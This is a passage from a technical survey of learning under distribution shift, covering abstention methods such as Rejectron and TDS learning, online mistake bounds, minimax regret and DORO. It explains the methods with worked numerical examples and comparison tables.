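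In this construction, only the inputs shift, and the same rule labels the training and test data. If the rule could also change, the adversary could reverse every test label. The guarantees below therefore assume that one rule in the class labels both data sets, or at least that some hypothesis in the class does well on both.

### Answering only where all consistent hypotheses agree

The adversary succeeds by testing on inputs where the hypotheses that fit the training data disagree, so a learner can refuse to answer there. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that certifies its answer for an input only if every hypothesis in its class that is consistent with the training data gives that input the same label. If the true rule is in the class, it is one of those hypotheses, so every certified answer is correct under any test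 distribution.

No learner can safely certify a prediction on an input where two hypotheses consistent with the training data disagree, because either hypothesis could be the true rule.

In the ten-point example, the learner certifies its answer for every input up to 4 and every input from 8 upwards, including one at a million, and abstains in between. To check an input, it can add the input to the training data with label 0, then with label 1 instead, and see each time whether some hypothesis in the class fits all the data. If this works for only one of the labels, the learner certifies that label.

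There is no limit on how often the learner abstains at test time, and it always abstains if an adversary tests only at 6. On the training distribution, the probability of abstaining is at most about θd/n, where θ is the disagreement coefficient from the discussion of active learning. Balcan and colleagues adapt this coefficient to shifted distributions and bound the certified share for several examples, such as linear classifiers when both distributions are close to log-concave (a family that includes the normal distribution). They also attach a radius to each answer, and the answer is correct as long as the adversary moved the input by less than that radius.

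For some simple classes, the certified region is almost empty. Suppose each hypothesis outputs 1 inside an interval on the line and 0 outside it, and every training example has label 0. Any unseen input could lie in a tiny interval of 1s that contains no training input. The learner can therefore certify only the training inputs, and it abstains on nearly every new case even if the test distribution matches the training distribution.

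### Abstaining with the help of unlabelled test data

The learner can answer more often if it sees the test inputs before deciding where to abstain. In the interval example, all inputs labelled 1 must lie in a single gap between neighbouring training inputs. If the learner abstains in every gap that contains more than k test inputs and answers 0 elsewhere, it makes at most k errors.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a method for every class of finite VC dimension. In its model, PQ learning, the learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from an arbitrary distribution Q. It outputs a hypothesis h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. The probability that a test input from Q lies in S and h mislabels it must be small, and so must the probability that an input from P lies outside S. The definition cannot also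 limit how often the learner declines to answer on inputs from Q, because Q may consist entirely of inputs that nobody could label from the training data.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows when a perfect hypothesis exists:

1. Fit a hypothesis h to the training data, and let S contain all inputs.
2. Among the hypotheses that agree with h on every training input, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs in S.
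3. If it disagrees on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, remove from S every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.

Suppose h is the cut-off at 6 in the ten-point example and ε is 15%. Of ten test inputs, three are at 7, one is at 5 and six are above 8. The cut-off at 8 fits the training data but disagrees with h on the three inputs at 7, so the learner removes everything from 6 up to 8. The best remaining candidate disagrees with h only at 5, which is 10% of the test inputs. This is below ε, so the learner stops. It answers 0 at 5, which is the only input where it may be wrong.

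The error bound holds because the true rule is a candidate in step 2. If h and the true rule disagreed on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs still in S, the algorithm would not have stopped.

For rejections, each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. S is therefore the region where at most about 1/ε hypotheses all agree, and describing it is about as complex as learning with VC dimension d/ε. No training input is ever removed from S, so by a standard argument a new input from P falls outside it with probability of about d/(εn). Setting this equal to ε gives

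n ≈ d/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, or equivalently an error and rejection rate of about √(d/n). Ordinary realizable learning needs only d/ε. For d = 10 and ε = 5%, these formulas give 4,000 and 200 examples. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled test data. Their explicit bound is much larger. With δ = 5%, it takes about 440,000 labelled examples, and as many test inputs, to guarantee at most 5% rejections on P and 10% errors on Q.

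The share of test inputs rejected is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. If 20% of the test scans come from a new machine and the rest are unchanged, the learner rejects at most 20% + ε of all test scans. Another bound is often better for reweighted data. If no case is more than Λ times as common in the test data as in the training data, the learner rejects at most Λε of the test cases. For the group that grew from 5% to 50% in an earlier example, Λ is 10, so with ε = 1% this bound is 10%, while the total variation bound is 46%.

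The guarantee also holds against an adversary who sees h before choosing the test inputs. The learner still chooses S after that, whereas the problem was impossible when the adversary moved last. Choosing S last requires the test inputs to arrive in a batch, or the user to accept that some answers will be withdrawn later.

An experiment with handwritten letters shows why the batch matters. Goldwasser and colleagues found one misclassified image for each of eight letters and added 3,000 nearly identical copies of each to the test set. SelectiveNet, a neural network that decides when to abstain without seeing the test data, had an error rate of 77% on these tests, but only 0.8% when the added images were capital letters. A simplified version of their method, which trains a classifier to tell training images from test images, had low error and rejected few ordinary letters in both cases.

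The promise is weaker when no hypothesis is perfect. If the best hypothesis errs on up to a fraction η of both distributions, no learner can in general get both the error and the rejection rate below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%. The learner can also abstain mainly on groups that are underrepresented in the training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using PQ learning for tasks such as classifying gender from photographs.

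### Rejecting the whole test set

Step 2 of Rejectron amounts to fitting the training labels while giving as many test inputs as possible the opposite label from h. Usually no hypothesis does this perfectly, and finding the best one is computationally hard even for simple classes.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, therefore require a weaker guarantee. Their TDS learner either rejects the entire test set or accepts it and outputs a hypothesis. If it accepts, the hypothesis must have test error at most ε. If the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it must accept. Both conditions must hold with high probability, and the test distribution can be arbitrary.

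One method compares moments, which are averages of products of the input features. The learner rejects if any moment up to some degree differs noticeably between the test inputs and the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. This works if every rule in the class lies between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared gap is small on the training distribution. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, a polynomial that fits the rule well in training also fits it well at test time.

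For linear classifiers on m normally distributed features, Klivans and colleagues combine this test with the idea behind certified regions. If the training data contain enough examples of both labels, the learner can estimate the boundary precisely and check that few test inputs fall where nearby boundaries disagree. If nearly all labels are the same, it uses the moments to check that the test inputs do not extend far in any direction, then always predicts the common label. The running time is m^(log(1/ε)), up to a constant factor in the exponent. For convex sets with normally distributed inputs, by contrast, every TDS learner needs time exponential in m, while ordinary learning needs time exponential only in about √m.

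Because the learner sees no test labels, it cannot detect a change in the labelling rule. Two hospitals with the same kinds of scans but opposite labelling conventions would pass any test of this sort, and the hypothesis could then be wrong on every test scan. The error bounds in the theorems therefore depend on λ, the smallest sum of training and test error that any single hypothesis achieves. The test error of an accepted hypothesis is at most a constant times λ, plus ε, and no TDS learner can avoid some dependence on λ. For the two hospitals, λ is 100%, so the bound allows any test error.

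The moment test may also reject a test set whose distribution differs from the training distribution by much less than ε, although such a shift could hardly change the error. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives learners that must accept whenever the total variation distance is at most about ε. The learner looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs. Some threshold on that square then marks off a region with far more test inputs than training inputs. The learner removes the region and searches again. The same procedure gave the first PQ learners whose running time is not exponential in the number of features for several standard classes, including linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs.

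In May 2026, Klivans, Patel and colleagues, in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that rejecting whole test sets is no easier than rejecting single inputs if the training distribution can be arbitrary. When a TDS learner rejects, it has distinguished a batch of N test inputs from a batch of N training inputs. Swapping the inputs one at a time turns one batch into the other, so some single swap must affect the decision. This provides a test for individual inputs that beats chance by about 1/N. By repeating the argument within smaller and smaller regions, they divide the input space into three kinds of region:

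- The TDS learner accepts, and its hypothesis supplies the answers.
- Test inputs are far more common than training inputs, and the new learner abstains.
- Training inputs are far more common than test inputs, and any label will do because few test cases fall there.

The result is a PQ learner, so known hardness results for PQ learning also apply to TDS learning. Even for linear classifiers, an efficient TDS learner for arbitrary training distributions would solve a long-standing open problem about learning logical formulas. A learner that can query the labels of inputs it chooses before receiving the test set avoids this obstacle for linear classifiers.

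Algorithms that make assumptions about the training distribution have kept improving. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) requires only a small average gap between the two polynomials, rather than a small average squared gap. For a logical formula that joins s conditions with "or", over m uniformly random binary features, this lowers the exponent of m in the running time from about √s to about log²s. The filter also uses the fitted classifier's labels. It removes test inputs where a polynomial, restricted to inputs with one predicted label, is much larger than it was in training.

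Their bound on the test error is lower when more rejections are allowed. Suppose the hypothesis with the smallest combined error is wrong on 1% of each distribution. Allowing 20% rejections on the training distribution then limits the test error to 1% + 2%/0.2 = 11%, plus ε. With 10% rejections, the limit is 21%, plus ε.

### Excluding concentrated test distributions

Loukas and colleagues restrict the adversary instead of letting the learner abstain. They fix a bounded domain of inputs and allow every distribution on it whose entropy is at most γ below that of the uniform distribution. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. A distribution that is uniform over a fraction e^(−γ) of the domain is exactly at this limit, so with γ = 0.5 the test inputs can concentrate evenly on 61% of the domain, but not on a single point.

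This gap equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, so the family is a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius γ centred on the uniform distribution instead of the training distribution. The earlier map from ordinary to worst-case error applies unchanged. With γ = 0.5, a hypothesis that errs on 1% of the domain has a worst-case error of 22.2%. The simplified bound of Loukas and colleagues,

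(γ + log 2) / log(1/p),

gives 26%, where p is the error under the uniform distribution.

They also prove that uniform training data are the best choice if the learner can reach the same error, below 50%, whatever the training distribution. For example, suppose half of the domain gets only 1% of the training data. A hypothesis with a training error of 1% could be wrong on that entire half, so its worst-case error with γ = 0.5 could be about 95%. The theorem does not account for sampling error or any tendency of a model to generalise well to unfamiliar inputs. If the data are not uniform, the learner can weight each example by the inverse of its estimated density, usually with a cap so that a few examples don't dominate. In the experiments of Loukas and colleagues, this helped when they could estimate the density reasonably well.

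The restriction has to be strong for the guarantee to be useful. To allow test distributions that are uniform over any 1% of the domain, γ must be 4.6. Guaranteeing a worst-case error of 10% then requires an error of about 4 × 10⁻²² on the uniform distribution. The problem worsens as the number of features grows. For example, confining each of 100 features to half its range gives a gap of 69.

### Limiting the number of mistakes

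In online learning, inputs arrive one at a time in any order, and the learner sees the correct label after each prediction. An adversary can still cause a mistake on an unfamiliar input, but the learner then knows more about the rule. If the class is finite, the learner can predict with a majority vote of the hypotheses that fit all earlier labels. Every mistake eliminates at least half of these hypotheses, so with a class of 1,024, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, no matter how long the sequence is.

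For infinite classes, the Littlestone dimension replaces the VC dimension. It is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) states that the best possible bound over n rounds is the smaller of this dimension and n. Cut-offs on a line have infinite Littlestone dimension, although their VC dimension is 1. The adversary can always present an input in the middle of the remaining gap and declare the prediction wrong, and some cut-off will still fit all the labels.

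This difficulty disappears if the learner knows the inputs in advance, even without their labels. Cut-offs can label T known inputs in at most T + 1 ways, so the majority vote makes at most about 20 mistakes on a million inputs. In general, the number of mistakes is at most the smaller of the Littlestone dimension and about d log T. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) achieves the optimal bound with about T^(d+1) checks of whether a set of labels fits the class, or about a trillion for d = 3 and T = 1,000.

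These bounds do not limit when mistakes happen, so a mistake could fall on the most important decision. A learner can sometimes avoid this by requesting labels before it makes any decisions. If it can always find an input on which the remaining hypotheses split evenly, it can identify the correct one among |H| hypotheses with about log₂|H| labels, and it then makes no mistakes on any distribution. But suppose the class contains a basic rule and a million variants, each differing from it on a single, distinct input. If the basic rule is correct, each label eliminates at most one variant, so the learner may need a million labels to be sure.

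Abstention helps in the online setting as well. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) studies a model in which inputs come from a fixed "clean" distribution, but an adversary can insert any number of others. The learner does not know which inputs the adversary inserted. It is penalized for every mistake, but for abstaining only on clean inputs.

In November 2026, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, found nearly optimal learners for this model. If the learner knows the clean distribution, it can measure how much uncertainty remains among the consistent hypotheses. It does so by computing how likely k random clean inputs are to admit all 2ᵏ labellings, multiplying this probability by βᵏ, and adding up the results for k from 0 to d. The learner abstains if this total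 would stay large under both possible labels for the new input. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave the larger total, and a mistake reduces the total by at least a quarter. The total starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and cannot fall below 1, so the number of mistakes is at most

d log(1 + β) / log(4/3).

The expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most 2T/β. For d = 10, T = 1,000,000 rounds and β = 1,000,000, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and, on average, abstains on at most two clean inputs.

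The guarantee is weaker if the clean distribution is unknown. When the adversary fixes the inserted inputs in advance, the learner can keep mistakes and clean abstentions to about √(dT) each, or roughly 3,200 in the same example, ignoring constants. Blanchard and colleagues proved that this is the best possible rate. Edelman and Goel (2026) had already shown in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that a total of about √T mistakes and clean abstentions is unavoidable even for d = 1. Their adversary divides the sequence into about √T blocks, only one of which is clean, and the learner cannot tell which. If the learner abstains on an input, the chance that the input's block is clean is about 1/√T. If it predicts, it has about the same chance of being wrong, because roughly one input in √T has a label the learner could not have foreseen.

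### The options side by side

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, except in the mistake bounds. m is the number of features, and T is the number of rounds.

| Approach | Information needed | Guarantee | What the user gives up | Computational cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified region (Balcan and colleagues) | Labelled training data | No errors on certified inputs | Any limit on unanswered test inputs | Two fits per input; efficient for linear classifiers |
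| Abstaining on single inputs (Goldwasser and colleagues) | d/ε² labelled examples and as many unlabelled test inputs | Test error and rejections of ordinary inputs of order ε | Answers on unfamiliar inputs, and final answers before the batch is complete | About 1/ε fits, each hard in general |
| Rejecting the test set (Klivans and colleagues, 2023) | Labelled training data, usually from a standard distribution, and unlabelled test inputs | Error at most ε if the learner accepts | Possibly every answer, even after a tiny shift | m^O(log(1/ε)) for linear classifiers with normal inputs |
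| Tolerant rejection (Goel and colleagues) | The same | The same, and the learner accepts shifts of about ε | Possibly every answer after a larger shift | The same for linear classifiers with normal inputs |
| High-entropy test data (Loukas and colleagues) | A bounded domain, and uniform or reweighted training data | The Kullback–Leibler map with radius γ | Protection against concentrated test data | Ordinary training, plus density estimation if the data are not uniform |
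| Online learning, any sequence | The correct label after each prediction | Mistakes at most the Littlestone dimension, which may be infinite | Control over when mistakes happen | Often very high, since the learner must track all consistent hypotheses |
| Online learning with abstention (Blanchard and colleagues) | The correct label after each round | About d log T mistakes if the clean distribution is known, √(dT) if not | Answers on some inserted inputs | Direct calculation examines up to about Tᵈ sets of inputs |

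## Is the worst-case risk the right thing to minimise?

A learner that minimises the worst-case risk can choose a poor hypothesis when one distribution in the family is hard for every hypothesis, some training labels are wrong, or the family does not match the shifts that occur. Each problem has partial remedies, but each remedy gives up some protection or requires more information from the user.

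### One distribution that is hard for every hypothesis

Suppose the test data come from one of two distributions, A or B, and the class contains two hypotheses. The regret of a hypothesis on a distribution is its error there minus the smallest error any hypothesis in the class has there.

| | Error on A | Error on B | Worst-case risk | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40 points (on B) |
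| Hypothesis 2 | 41% | 0% | 41% | 1 point (on A) |

Minimising the worst-case risk selects hypothesis 1, which is one point better than hypothesis 2 on A but 40 points worse on B. Minimising the worst-case regret selects hypothesis 2. The excess worst-case risk does not reflect the loss on B, because it is zero for hypothesis 1.

Unequal noise can have the same effect. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, consider a forecaster who must state one probability f for an event whose true probability μ may be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Under squared loss, the risk is

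(f − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The second term is noise that no forecast can remove, and it is largest at μ = 50%. Minimising the worst-case risk gives f = 50%, which has a regret of 1/4 when the event is certain. Minimising the worst-case regret instead gives f = 75%, which keeps the regret to at most 1/16 but raises the loss at μ = 50% from 0.25 to about 0.31.

*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) compares regret with another correction, the "negative reward", which subtracts the squared error of always predicting zero. Suppose the average outcome is 1 at one site and 4 at another, and the learner must predict a single number for both. If the noise has variance 1 at both sites, minimising the worst-case squared error gives a prediction of 2.5. If the variance at the first site rises to 10, the prediction falls to 1, although neither average has changed.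 Using regret gives 2.5 in both cases, while using negative reward gives 1 because it favours predictions close to zero.

Freni and colleagues prove that a bound on regret over a list of distributions also holds for their mixtures. A hypothesis's error on a mixture is the weighted average of its errors on the listed distributions. The best achievable error on the mixture is at least the weighted average of the best errors on those distributions, because the same hypothesis must be used on all of them. The regret on the mixture therefore cannot exceed the largest regret on the list.

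### Learning with small regret

Agarwal and Zhang assume that the learner sees examples only from P and has a finite list of weight functions. Each function turns P into one possible test distribution, and no weight exceeds B. Their method has two steps:

1. For each weight function, find the hypothesis with the smallest weighted loss on the sample, and record that loss as a benchmark.
2. Choose the hypothesis whose largest gap to the benchmarks is smallest.

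With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of this hypothesis on every distribution in the family is at most the smallest worst-case regret in the class plus a constant times

√(BD/n) + BD/n.

Here D is the logarithm of the number of hypotheses needed to approximate the whole class, plus the logarithm of the number of weight functions divided by δ. An allowance of ε therefore requires about BD/ε² examples. For subpopulations that make up at least a fraction α of the population, B is 1/α, so the number of examples has the same form as for CVaR.

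The theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the prediction. It also requires a finite approximation of the class, which excludes the 0–1 loss for most infinite classes. The guarantee is useful only if some hypothesis has small regret on every distribution. The two hospitals with opposite labelling conventions don't meet this condition if the class contains both conventions. The best error at each hospital is then zero, so regret equals error, and every hypothesis has regret of at least 50% at one or both hospitals.

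Regret can also be easier to estimate than risk, because the difference between the losses of two similar predictors fluctuates much less than either loss. For squared loss and a convex class (one that contains every average of its members), the allowance falls as BD/n if some hypothesis has near-zero regret on every distribution. Under the same conditions, the excess worst-case risk may fall as slowly as 1/√n, even with two distributions.

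Agarwal and Zhang compute the hypothesis with the Hedge game from multi-distribution learning, using regret in place of error. The method needs one fit for each benchmark and one for each round. Their analysis suggests n² rounds for a sample of size n, which means a million fits when n is 1,000.

The game's guarantee applies to a random choice among the fitted hypotheses. Agarwal and Zhang state that one of these hypotheses also achieves the bound alone, but this can fail if the class is not convex. In the earlier game, G had errors of 10% and 40%, and H had errors of 30% and 10%, so their worst-case regrets are 30 and 20 points. A third hypothesis with a 29% error on both distributions would have a regret of 19 points on each, which makes it the best single choice. The game would never select it, because on every mixture of the distributions, either G or H has a lower error.

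### When regret makes the worse choice

Regret depends on which other hypotheses are in the class. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three hypotheses, shown here with the second and third differing by one point on the first distribution.

| | Loss on the first distribution | Loss on the second | Worst-case risk | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60 points |
| K | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50 points |
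| L | 51% | 40% | 51% | 51 points |

Minimising worst-case regret selects K, which is one point better than L on the first distribution and 50 points worse on the second. Minimising worst-case risk selects L, which Agarwal and Zhang consider the better choice. The regret criterion selects K because J sets a benchmark of 0% on the first distribution. Without J, that benchmark would be 50%, the worst-case regret of L would fall to one point, and both criteria would select L. Adding hypotheses to a class can therefore lead to a worse choice under the regret criterion, even if nobody would use the new hypotheses.

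A hypothesis with small regret can also have a large error. In the first example, hypothesis 2 has a regret of one percentage point on A but an error of 41% there. A user who must keep the error below a fixed level on every distribution needs a bound on risk. Regret suits a user who wants to avoid doing much worse than necessary on any distribution.

Being close to the best on every distribution requires small worst-case regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this point for reinforcement learning, where the learner outputs a policy, a rule for choosing actions. A policy within ε of the best under every shift has worst-case regret of at most ε, so it is within ε of minimising worst-case regret. The converse, that a policy close to minimising worst-case regret is close to the best under every shift, holds only when some single policy can be close to the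 best under every shift.

### Wrong labels among the largest losses

The dual form shows that worst-case training gives most weight to the examples with the largest losses, which often include mislabelled ones. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether people will reoffend. Training for CVaR or a chi-square ball gave lower and less stable accuracy than ordinary training.

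The researchers then removed the 200 training examples with the largest losses under an ordinary model, retrained the model, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. Both kinds of worst-case training now worked well. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, the results of ordinary training changed little, but both worst-case methods became much worse and less stable. The flipped labels are more direct evidence that wrong labels harm worst-case training, because removing high-loss examples can remove correct but difficult cases as well as wrong labels.

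For their remedy, Zhai and colleagues assume that a share κ of the training data may come from an arbitrary distribution. The refined objective is the smallest worst-case risk achievable by removing a share κ of the data. In practice, the algorithm drops the largest losses in each batch and computes the adversary's weights on the rest.

In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 data points were mislabelled, and a hypothesis that predicted every true label had an apparent CVaR of 20% at level 5%. If the learner discards the 1% of the data with the highest loss, the apparent CVaR falls to zero.

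The next table gives accuracy on the worst group for two of the methods, with and without discarding. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, and the CivilComments task is to detect toxic online comments.

| Data set | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with discarding | Chi-square | Chi-square with discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
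| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

Discarding helped in every comparison, although the chi-square gain on CelebA is well within the margin of error. Zhai and colleagues chose the settings and the final model using validation data with group labels. They also tried to select models without them, for example by picking the one with the lowest CVaR, but found no satisfactory method.

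### An error that more data cannot remove

Contamination limits what any learner can achieve, even with unlimited data. Suppose a hypothesis appears to err on 1% of the training distribution under the 0–1 loss, and up to 1% of that distribution may be contaminated. The errors may all be contamination, making the true error zero, or they may all be real. The worst-case error over a chi-square ball of radius 0.5 is 0% in the first case and 10.9% in the second, but no learner can distinguish the two cases because they produce identical training data.

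For general losses, the damage depends on how heavy the tails are. Zhai and colleagues prove that discarding leaves an excess worst-case risk of the order shown below, and that no learner can do better in general. The numbers are for κ = 1%, in units of the loss's typical size, and omit constants that depend on α or ρ.

| Assumption about the loss | CVaR | Chi-square ball |
|---|---|---|
| Finite second moment | κ^(1/2), or 10% | no useful bound |
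| Finite fourth moment | κ^(3/4), or 3.2% | κ^(1/4), or 32% |
| Limit of very high moments | κ, or 1% | κ^(1/2), or 10% |

The chi-square ball suffers more because it puts no cap on the weight of a rare example.

### Outliers or a small group?

Discarding can also remove examples from the people worst-case training should protect. Suppose the ten examples with the largest losses have correct labels and come from patients with a rare condition. A hypothesis that is wrong about all ten again has a refined risk of zero when the learner discards 1% of the data. The objective depends only on the losses, so these ten examples affect it just as ten labelling mistakes would.

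The theory reflects this conflict. For a loss with mean square at most σ², Zhai and colleagues bound the risk on the worst group by the larger of three times the refined CVaR and

(3σ/α) · √(κ/(1 − κ)),

where α is the share of the smallest group. With σ = 1, α = 5% and κ = 1%, this term is about 6, so the bound guarantees nothing for a loss that never exceeds 1. Lowering the term to 10% would require a contaminated share of about three in a million. If the smallest group is half as large, the term doubles.

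On CelebA, discarding 0.5% of the data gave the highest worst-group accuracy, and discarding larger shares eventually lowered it. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so the learner would lose more than half of that group if all the discarded examples came from it. A user can reduce the conflict by checking the labels of the examples with the largest losses, or by recording group membership so that the learner doesn't discard most of one group.

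Another option is a family in which the worst case does not come from upweighting examples, such as the Wasserstein ball that Li and colleagues use with linear models. With a = 1 and a convex loss of limited slope, the worst-case risk equals the average loss plus a penalty on the model's weights, so a mislabelled example counts once instead of up to 1/α times. The learner still has to use robust statistics to estimate averages from corrupted data. However, this family describes small movements of the inputs and does not target small subpopulations.

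### A family that does not match the shift

If the family is too small, the guarantee does not cover the shift that occurs, as with the hospital's new scanner. If it is too large, the user can end up accepting extra error to guard against shifts that may never occur. For example, choosing hypothesis B over A in case the 5% group grows adds 1.35 points of error, with no benefit if the group never grows.

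Many shifts within a family do no harm. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that the effect of a change in group shares on overall risk depends on the size of the change, how much the groups' risks differ, and whether the high-risk groups grow or shrink. If the small group grows from 5% to 15%, A's error rises by 3.9 points and B's by 0.6. If the group disappears, A's error falls by 1.95 points.

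The type of shift can matter more than the radius. If a group's share grows from 5% to 15% and nothing changes within the groups, the chi-square divergence is about 0.105. The table compares two families with this radius.

| Family of radius 0.105 | Worst-case error of A | Worst-case error of B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the group shares may change | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Any reweighting of individual cases | 10.7% | 13.6% |

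So a user who chose the radius correctly but allowed any reweighting would choose A, even though B does better under the shift that motivated the radius.

If one rule is right for every distribution in the family, the size of the family matters less. Duchi and Namkoong show that, in a correctly specified linear model with symmetric, single-peaked noise, the true coefficients minimise both the average squared error and its worst case over any divergence ball. Worst-case training may need more data than average-case training to estimate them.

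The user's choice of α matters when groups need different predictions. Suppose 90% of the outcomes are centred on 0 and 10% on 10, and the learner must predict one number. Minimising the average squared error gives 1. CVaR is the average squared error over only the fraction α of examples with the largest errors. As α falls from 1 towards zero, the prediction that minimises CVaR moves from 1 towards 5, the midpoint of the groups. The learner does not need to know which group each example belongs to.

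### A shrinking radius and a fixed one

Some papers use a radius that shrinks as the sample grows, which protects against sampling error in the training data but not against a later shift. By the earlier formula for small chi-square balls, a radius of 1.35/n adds 1.64 standard errors to the average loss, the usual margin for a one-sided 95% confidence limit.

If the radius shrinks as the sample grows, a hypothesis that errs on 1% of the sample has a worst-case risk of 1.16% with 10,000 examples and 1.02% with a million. With a fixed radius of 0.5, the worst-case risk is 10.9% in both cases, because more examples do not make a shift smaller.

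A shrinking radius can help a learner whose test data come from P. The argument of Zeng and Lam, in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, takes three steps:

1. Suppose the ball around the sample contains P. The chosen hypothesis then has a standard risk no larger than its worst-case risk over the ball.
2. That worst-case risk is no larger than the worst-case risk of the best hypothesis for P, because the learner minimised it.
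3. The excess standard risk is therefore at most the amount by which the ball raises the risk of that best hypothesis.

The bound involves the loss of only one hypothesis in the class, so it does not depend on how rich the class is. Zeng and Lam apply it to the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, over a set of smooth functions. The required radius is of order 1/√n for n examples. If their two constants equal 1, about 19,000 examples guarantee an excess standard risk of at most 5% with 95% confidence, for any class. However, the loss of the best hypothesis must be smooth in the required sense, which usually excludes the 0–1 loss.

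### Choosing the radius and the order

Duchi and Namkoong call how to choose the divergence and radius an open question and offer two heuristics. In the first, the user divides the training data into five equal groups by outcome value and trains on 80% of each group with various values of k and ρ. The user then keeps the values that give the smallest worst-group loss on the remaining 20%. In the second, the user tunes k and ρ on a small data set from a subpopulation that is harder than average.

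Both heuristics were tested on simulated data in which a hidden variable G between 0 and 1 changed the relation between inputs and outcomes, and values near 0 were less common. The second heuristic used 1,000 training examples and 100 extra examples with G = 0.5. The resulting model did well at G = 0 and lost little average performance, even though the extra examples were far from G = 0. The first heuristic also balanced performance at G = 0 with average performance but was somewhat conservative.

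Both heuristics use variation the user can observe as a proxy for future shifts, so they can fail if a future shift is of a different kind. The formal guarantee still covers only distributions in the chosen ball.

Setting α from the size of the smallest group is not always best either. On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues found the highest worst-group accuracy with discarding and α = 25%, about thirty times the smallest group's share of the data.

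A user with records from several years or sites can estimate the radius more directly, from measured changes in group shares and error rates. The earlier estimate from rebuilt image test sets, a chi-square radius of at least 0.026, indicates the scale of one kind of change, but shifts in other applications may be larger or smaller.

### Letting only the inputs shift

An adversary who reweights pairs of inputs and labels can seek out cases where the label is wrong by chance. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, remove this power. Their adversary may change how often each input appears, but the probabilities of the labels for a given input stay the same. The worst-case risk over subpopulations of share at least α becomes

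min over η of { η + (1/α) E[(L(x) − η)₊] },

where L(x) is the expected loss at input x. This is the CVaR formula applied after averaging out the label noise.

Suppose a rule predicts the more probable label for every input, but 10% of labels are flipped at random. An adversary who can pick any 5% of the cases can pick only those with flipped labels, so the rule's worst-case error is 100%. If the adversary can choose only by input, the rule's error is 10% for every choice. A second rule that gives the opposite label on 5% of inputs then has a worst-case error of 90%, because the adversary can pick exactly those inputs. Restricting the family to distributions chosen by input therefore distinguishes two rules that both have a worst-case error of 100% under the larger family.

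Duchi and colleagues illustrate this with a regression in which 85% of the data have noisy outcomes and the other 15% follow a different pattern without noise. Ordinary training fits the majority. An adversary who reweights input-outcome pairs also picks mostly majority cases, because their noise produces large losses. The fitted line worked for both groups only when the adversary was restricted to reweighting inputs.

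L(x) is hard to estimate because most data sets contain only one label for each input. If annotators can label the same input repeatedly, the error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of inputs or the number of labels per input, whichever is smaller. For α = 10% and an error of 5%, the bound requires about 40,000 inputs with about 40,000 labels each, ignoring constants.

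When repeated labels are unavailable, Duchi and colleagues assume that L(x) changes smoothly with x and minimise an upper bound on the worst-case risk. With ten features, one version of their guarantee has an error term that falls as n^(−1/11), so halving that term requires about 2,000 times as many examples. Their experiments gave better results than this rate suggests, and they think the bound is conservative.

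The assumption about labels can also be false. It is reasonable when annotators choose the label from the input alone, as they do for many photographs. In predicting reoffending, an unrecorded factor such as income may affect the outcome and differ between groups, so people with the same recorded features can have different risks. Duchi and colleagues also give a version that allows for a limited effect of such factors, though its bound is looser.

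### Restricting how inputs can move

The user can restrict the directions in which inputs move as well as the distance. Zhu, Wu and Xie (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations*, study inputs arranged as a table, such as electricity demand by region and hour. Every change must combine a few regional patterns with a few daily patterns. The patterns are the same for all inputs, but the amounts can differ. This can represent a heat wave that raises afternoon demand across several regions, but it excludes unrelated changes in every cell.

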